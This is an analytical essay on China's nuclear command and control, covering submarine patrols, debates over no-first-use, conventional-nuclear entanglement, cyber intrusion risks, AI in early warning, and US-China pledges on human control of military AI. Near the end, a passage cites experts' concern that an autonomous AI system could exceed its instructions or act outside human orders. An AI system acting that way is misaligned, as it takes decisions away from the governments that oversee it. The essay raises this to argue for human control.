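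Cunningham thought this problem might lead China's leaders to consider pre-delegation. She did not know whether the submarines would carry missiles in peacetime or what part the navy played in handling warheads.

The submarines' movements are now better known than their payloads. China has six Type 094 missile submarines, each with 12 launch tubes. The Pentagon described their patrols as "near-continuous" from 2021. Satellite images from 8 March 2026 show four of them at their base on Hainan Island and the other two at a shipyard, so none was on patrol that day. Some American officials have told Kristensen and colleagues that the submarines carry nuclear warheads on patrol, but this is unconfirmed. Giving the navy warheads in peacetime would depart significantly from the CMC's past reluctance to let the services hold them.

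China has so far limited the communication problem by keeping its submarines close to home. The Type 094 is noisy by American and Russian standards, so in a war the navy would probably keep it in protected waters in the South China Sea or the Bohai Sea, off northern China. The newer JL-3 missile, with a range of about 10,000 kilometres, can reach the north-western United States from the Bohai Sea but not from the South China Sea. Short distances and escort ships should make it easier to communicate with the submarines. A quieter submarine that patrolled the open ocean would be safer from attack but much harder to command.

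### Peter Pry's objection

Peter Vincent Pry, who had served in the CIA and as chief of staff of a congressional commission on electromagnetic pulse attack, rejected the mainstream view in an August 2019 Washington Times article. His main claims were that China's no-first-use policy is disinformation, that China may already keep warheads on its missiles, and that its submarines go to sea armed.

To support his claim about no first use, Pry pointed to the Soviet Union, which professed such a policy while planning a massive first strike. He also argued from common sense that China, without good radars or satellites, would lose its weapons to a surprise attack, so its planners would want to strike first if they had intelligence that an attack was coming.

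The Soviet example shows that such a pledge can be false, but it doesn't show that China's is. In his argument from common sense, Pry also overlooks hidden missiles. Kristensen and colleagues argue that even a major nuclear power could not stop China from retaliating with some of its missiles, because the launchers are in tunnels across large mountain ranges. Pry also based his argument on China's lack of warning satellites, which it has since acquired, so the pressure to strike first should now be weaker.

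Cunningham takes the no-first-use pledge seriously mainly because it has affected how the missile force prepares. A force that plans only to retaliate does not develop operations for striking first, and in the interview she said a first strike would mean launching outside established protocols and training. She found a dissertation in which a missile officer considered what a first-use campaign might involve, including a nuclear explosion in space if a war over Taiwan was going badly. The official teaching materials she studied contained no such campaign.

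Pry could reply that China planted those materials. A former American military attaché gives some support to this suspicion in the Pacific Forum's *Nuclear Disinformation, or Reassuring Policy?*. He had rarely managed to obtain top secret Chinese documents, yet he counted about eight original copies of the missile force's textbook in the Washington area alone. But the leaked materials also discuss lowering the nuclear threshold, which would be odd in a forgery meant to reassure foreigners.

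Pry's argument is stronger on what leaders would do in a crisis, since the pledge can constrain training and procurement and still fail in an emergency. He doubted that leaders would keep the pledge if they had convincing intelligence of an imminent American attack. Horowitz raised a similar doubt with Cunningham about a threat to the regime's survival, and she agreed that first use was possible, though it would be a big departure from doctrine. She had already written in *Managing US-China Nuclear Risks*, a 2020 paper for an Australian audience, that China's new capabilities could enable a shift to a first-use strategy.

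Pry supported his second claim mostly by asking how outsiders could know that China's missiles, which sit in sealed canisters, had no warheads. Satellite images cannot show whether they do. The Pentagon's description of some units at heightened readiness is consistent with a few missiles being armed, but it does not suggest that China arms the whole force. Pry also relied on a Russian general's 2012 estimate of up to 1,800 Chinese warheads. That is almost three times the Nuclear Notebook's figure for 2026, by which time the arsenal had grown rapidly for years. Kristensen and colleagues can match even the Pentagon's figure of just over 600 to the launchers they can see only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos.

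Pry may well have been right that the submarines are armed. He argued that unarmed boats would be useless against a surprise attack, and that loading them in a crisis would be slow, visible and provocative enough to invite a first strike. The patrols since 2021 make more sense if the boats are armed, and private remarks by American officials also suggest that they are. Western military officials have said privately that the United States and its allies already try to track the submarines as if they were fully armed.

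## Conventional strikes, cyber attack and AI

A conventional war could endanger China's nuclear command system even if nobody intended to attack it. China formed its first conventional missile unit in 1993 and put it under the service that already ran the nuclear missiles. Cunningham reports that every Rocket Force base commands both conventional and nuclear brigades. When nuclear and conventional forces share bases, missiles or networks, which analysts call entanglement, an attack on one may hit the other.

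### A strike on a missile base

Suppose that in a war over Taiwan, conventional brigades under the base in Anhui province fire on American ships, and the United States bombs the base headquarters to stop them. The base's nuclear brigades are garrisoned elsewhere, so their missiles may be unharmed, but the brigades have lost the headquarters that normally passes them their orders. The CMC knows that an American strike has cut its nuclear chain of command but cannot tell from the damage whether that was the purpose. If it fears that an attack on the nuclear force has begun, it has reason to raise the alert level, which releases warheads from storage. The United States might see the warheads moving and have to guess whether China was protecting them or preparing to use them.

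Skip-echelon command would keep the nuclear brigades in touch with Rocket Force headquarters, so China's leaders would not have to use their missiles at once for fear of losing contact with the brigades. The leaders would still not know what the United States intended.

Cunningham found that the command systems of the conventional and nuclear units had been getting more separate. The systems had overlapped for bureaucratic reasons, and both kinds of unit likely used the same one until at least the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995 and 1996. The units then came to need different connections, because only the CMC can command a nuclear unit, but it can assign a conventional unit to a theatre command, one of the regional headquarters that run joint operations. A unit assigned this way has to coordinate its strikes with ships, aircraft and ground forces, so some conventional brigades are on the military's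 joint command platform. Kania (2019), in *Emerging Technologies, Emerging Challenges*, added that no nuclear units were known to be on the platform, although she saw signs that the two forces' communications and surveillance systems still partly depended on each other.

Cunningham warned that open sources could hardly confirm the trend and that China could reverse it at any time. Her evidence that conventional brigades gained a new network is stronger than her evidence that they left the old one. The CMC can still command them directly, so some shared links probably remain. In the Anhui example, separate networks would help little if both ran through the headquarters that the United States had bombed.

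Separate networks would also not help when the missiles themselves look alike. The intermediate-range DF-26 and the older DF-21 both have nuclear and conventional versions, and one version of the DF-21 is designed to hit ships. The US Navy would have strong reason to destroy anti-ship missiles early in a war, but American forces might not be able to tell a conventional launcher from a nuclear one. At sea, the low-frequency transmitters that reach China's missile submarines probably serve its attack submarines as well. If the United States bombed the transmitters to cut off the attack submarines, it would also cut off the submarines with nuclear missiles.

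Early-warning sensors may pose a similar problem, and a more serious one now than in 2019. At a 2018 air show, a Chinese state electronics company displayed a family of warning radars and satellites that it said could support missile defence, regional operations and strategic counterattacks. An enemy might attack such sensors purely to win the conventional war. A force that plans to ride out a nuclear attack could manage without them, but one that plans to launch on warning needs them to detect the attack in time.

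American weapons are ambiguous too. In an April 2026 article for the Jamestown Foundation, Alex Lewis Richter and Makena Tom cite a Chinese expert who wrote in 2022 that nobody can tell whether a Tomahawk cruise missile in flight carries a conventional or nuclear warhead. The expert thought this might push countries to consider using nuclear weapons first. Richter and Tom think China wants to detect cruise missiles and stealth aircraft mainly so it can shoot them down. If they are right, a cruise missile attack on the Anhui base would probably not trigger a launch on warning, and the greater danger would come afterwards, when leaders tried to work out what the strike meant.

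### Spying that looks like an attack

Cunningham mentions cyber attack only once in the 2019 report. She writes that Chinese analysts had long worried about a disarming American strike and had more recently begun to worry about cyber attacks on the nuclear command system. She expected both fears to drive investment in back-up communications and early warning.

Back-up links are a better defence against bombs than against hackers, because an intruder inside the network might also disable the alternative routes. China's other safeguards limit the damage, since officers can still carry an order by hand and a forged order cannot fire a missile that has no warhead on it. If China began to keep warheads on the missiles in its new silos, it would lose the second safeguard and depend more on its technical locks and its crews.

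Even an intruder who only wants information can cause a crisis, a problem Cunningham and Ben Buchanan examined in a 2020 article for the Texas National Security Review. Anyone who wants to spy on a military network or shut it down first has to find a way in, stay hidden and learn how the network is laid out. An attacker often has to do this long in advance, because it is hard to gain access at short notice. A Chinese technician who found American code on a command computer might therefore not know whether it was meant for spying or for an attack. Code that only copies files can sometimes be used later to install something destructive.

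China's leaders might dismiss such a discovery as ordinary espionage in peacetime, but in a crisis they would have to consider that the United States was preparing to cut off their missile force's communications before striking it. Washington might instead want reassurance that China had not raised its alert level, but the search itself could give China a reason to raise it.

The danger is greater if China relies on launching on warning. An intruder in the warning or command network could then prevent China from launching in time, and leaders may not want to wait for an investigation.

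AI could make intentions even harder to read. In September 2026, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) described proposals by Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University. Sisson worries that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and that the country it attacked might not be able to tell whether the attack was accidental or ordered. Jiang worries that one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and that the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate.

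Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyber attack on the other country's nuclear command system. Jiang wants an explicit ban on AI attacking such systems autonomously. Either rule would reduce the risk of an attack that no government ordered, but would not address the older problem of humans ordering intrusions to spy.

### Kania's companion paper

Cunningham's report does not mention AI. In a paper that the Nautilus Institute published seven weeks later, Kania builds on Cunningham's work and considers what AI, cloud computing, 5G mobile networks and quantum communications might add to the system.

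Cunningham thought China was likely to use AI in early warning, because its early warning was weak and its military wanted to improve it. Researchers at the Rocket Force's engineering university were publishing work on classifying satellite images with machine learning, in which a computer learns to recognise patterns from examples. Several Chinese companies had launched satellites with AI chips that process images in orbit instead of sending everything to the ground first. Kania cautioned that not all of this work was directly relevant to nuclear command.

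Cunningham cites a call by the CMC's Joint Staff Department to use AI to support decisions in commanding joint operations. She also cites reports that the navy would give its nuclear submarines an AI system to reduce the commanding officer's workload. Some Chinese defence academics expected war to become so fast that commanders would need such help. Kania left open whether the military would apply these ideas to nuclear decisions.

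The paper's discussion of communications deals mostly with technologies other than AI. Fifth-generation networks could move warning data faster. Quantum key distribution, which uses the behaviour of single particles of light to share encryption keys, could in theory protect orders from eavesdroppers and might one day reach submarines. American scientists doubted that it was reliable enough for nuclear command, and Kania thought it unwise to depend on it without further proof. Cunningham's account also suggests that China had a greater need to ensure that launch orders could get through after an attack, and quantum key distribution would not stop a bomb or a jammer from cutting the link.

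In 2019, Kania found no unambiguous evidence that China had put AI into its nuclear command system. She thought AI might make a crisis more stable by giving leaders a clearer picture of events and more confidence that they could respond in time. But it might also produce false alarms, partly because there is so little training data. No country has ever recorded a large nuclear missile attack, so a system meant to recognise one has to be trained on tests, simulations and guesses.

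Cunningham was also concerned that Chinese strategists worried mainly about false negatives, meaning real attacks that the sensors miss. They had less experience than the Americans and Russians with false positives, which are warnings of attacks that are not happening. False positives become the more dangerous mistake once a country can launch on warning.

### When two sensors become one answer

The usual protection against a false warning is to require that two different kinds of sensor detect the same attack, a rule that American specialists call dual phenomenology. Sunlight reflecting off clouds might trigger a false warning from an infrared satellite, but not from a radar.

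The rule works because the two sensors tend to fail for unrelated reasons. If, for illustration, each had a one-in-100 chance of reporting a false attack in a given month and their faults were independent, both would do so in the same month only once in 10,000 months on average. Even then, the false reports would confirm each other only if they came within the same few minutes. Much of this protection disappears if a single fault can affect both reports.

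China now has both the satellites and the radars to follow such a rule, but Richter and Tom argue that it likely does not follow one. They also argue that research on combining sensor data could make the rule harder to apply. In sensor fusion, a computer combines measurements from several sensors into one judgment of what the object is. A faint infrared signal and a faint radar echo may together mean much more than either does alone, and the system can keep working if one sensor fails. But an officer who sees only the combined result may not know whether both sensors detected a missile or whether one produced a very strong reading and the other almost nothing. With minutes to decide, the officer may accept the computer's high confidence without asking.

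Some of the Chinese experts they cite expect the opposite. They think AI could improve data quality, separate real alarms from false ones and give leaders more time to decide. That is plausible for familiar causes of error, such as reflections the system has often detected before, but less so for unfamiliar ones, and the most famous false alarms of the Cold War surprised the people who ran the systems. A command centre could also combine fusion with the two-sensor rule, using the fused result as an early alert but still requiring separate confirmation from satellite and radar before telling leaders that an attack was under way.

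The evidence that China has not done this is indirect. Much of it comes from articles in Chinese technical journals, including one by researchers linked to a missile test complex at Korla, in Xinjiang, who tried to recognise ballistic missiles faster and more automatically. Such articles show what engineers are working on, but not what the military has installed, let alone what procedure an officer must follow before alerting the leadership. Missile defence also needs fast, combined tracking data, so some of the research may have little to do with nuclear retaliation.

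Richter and Tom also have some evidence about attitudes. A 2018 study of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI found that the writers, unlike American military analysts, were mainly concerned with missed attacks. In November 2025, China's National Defense University published praise for a Rocket Force research director who had removed security measures that slowed down command and control. The second example is more troubling because it describes someone choosing speed over a safeguard, but it does not identify the measures, and some may have been only paperwork.

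Other Chinese writers have taken false alarms seriously. A 2021 article in the military's main newspaper used the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated nuclear retaliation. Richter and Tom think China is unlikely to have such a system. They acknowledge that it is hard to judge with high confidence whether China requires two sensors to agree. They would change their view if they found that fused data was only advisory, that separate algorithms assessed each type of sensor, or that Chinese leaders were discussing false alarms more openly. They have seen little of this in Chinese publications, but governments would normally keep the first two secret.

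American AI may affect Chinese nuclear policy sooner than Chinese AI does. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*, summarises a New York Times review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies. Chinese military researchers fear that AI will help the United States find, track and destroy China's missiles. Two of them, at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing, wrote that AI could cut American nuclear decision-making from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. Their estimate could influence Beijing even if it is wrong. One likely effect is to make any technology that promises faster warning more attractive.

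### Promises of human control

In November 2024, Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. This was an easy promise for China because its leaders have never let even their own generals make that decision, and they would be even less likely to leave it to a computer.

The principle covers the decision to launch but leaves out most of what comes before it. If an AI system reports an attack with 99 per cent confidence and a leader orders a launch in response, a human has still made the decision. Jiang has called for a shared definition of "meaningful human control" because the two governments could otherwise use the term to justify different degrees of automation. According to Baptista and Chen, Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute wrote in February 2026 that the principle was an important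 point of agreement, even as both countries showed signs of bringing AI further into their nuclear and related systems.

The talks widened in the autumn of 2026. According to the Chinese account of a September meeting in Washington, cited in Stan (2026), *'Always under human control'*, Xi told President Donald Trump that the two sides could continue their dialogue on AI and work together to prevent its misuse. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that the governments had agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. The White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, would meet by November.

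Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a television interview that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI and that no major military operation should start without a human (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). As he described it, the new understanding covers far more than the 2024 one but requires less, since being involved in a decision is weaker than controlling it. The two governments could also disagree about which operations are major. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted at the end of November that neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

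A channel for AI incidents could help with the kind of misunderstanding Sisson and Jiang describe. One government could tell the other that an intrusion was an accident, or that it was still investigating, before the other treated it as an attack. But this works only if someone in Beijing answers. Chinese officials refused American calls in February 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University has written that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leaders decide on a response, which may take days. The strict control from the top that Cunningham describes also makes a junior officer less likely to answer.

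A November 2026 paper from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, gives a more hopeful view of what the two countries could agree on. It says that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons by itself, although they have made no formal commitments to renounce one. It argues that agreements on AI and nuclear weapons would have better prospects than many others in either field if their designers considered what Beijing would accept. It also argues that diplomacy can keep up with AI because armed forces adopt new technology slowly, so an agreement reached now would still apply to systems that are years from their final form. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
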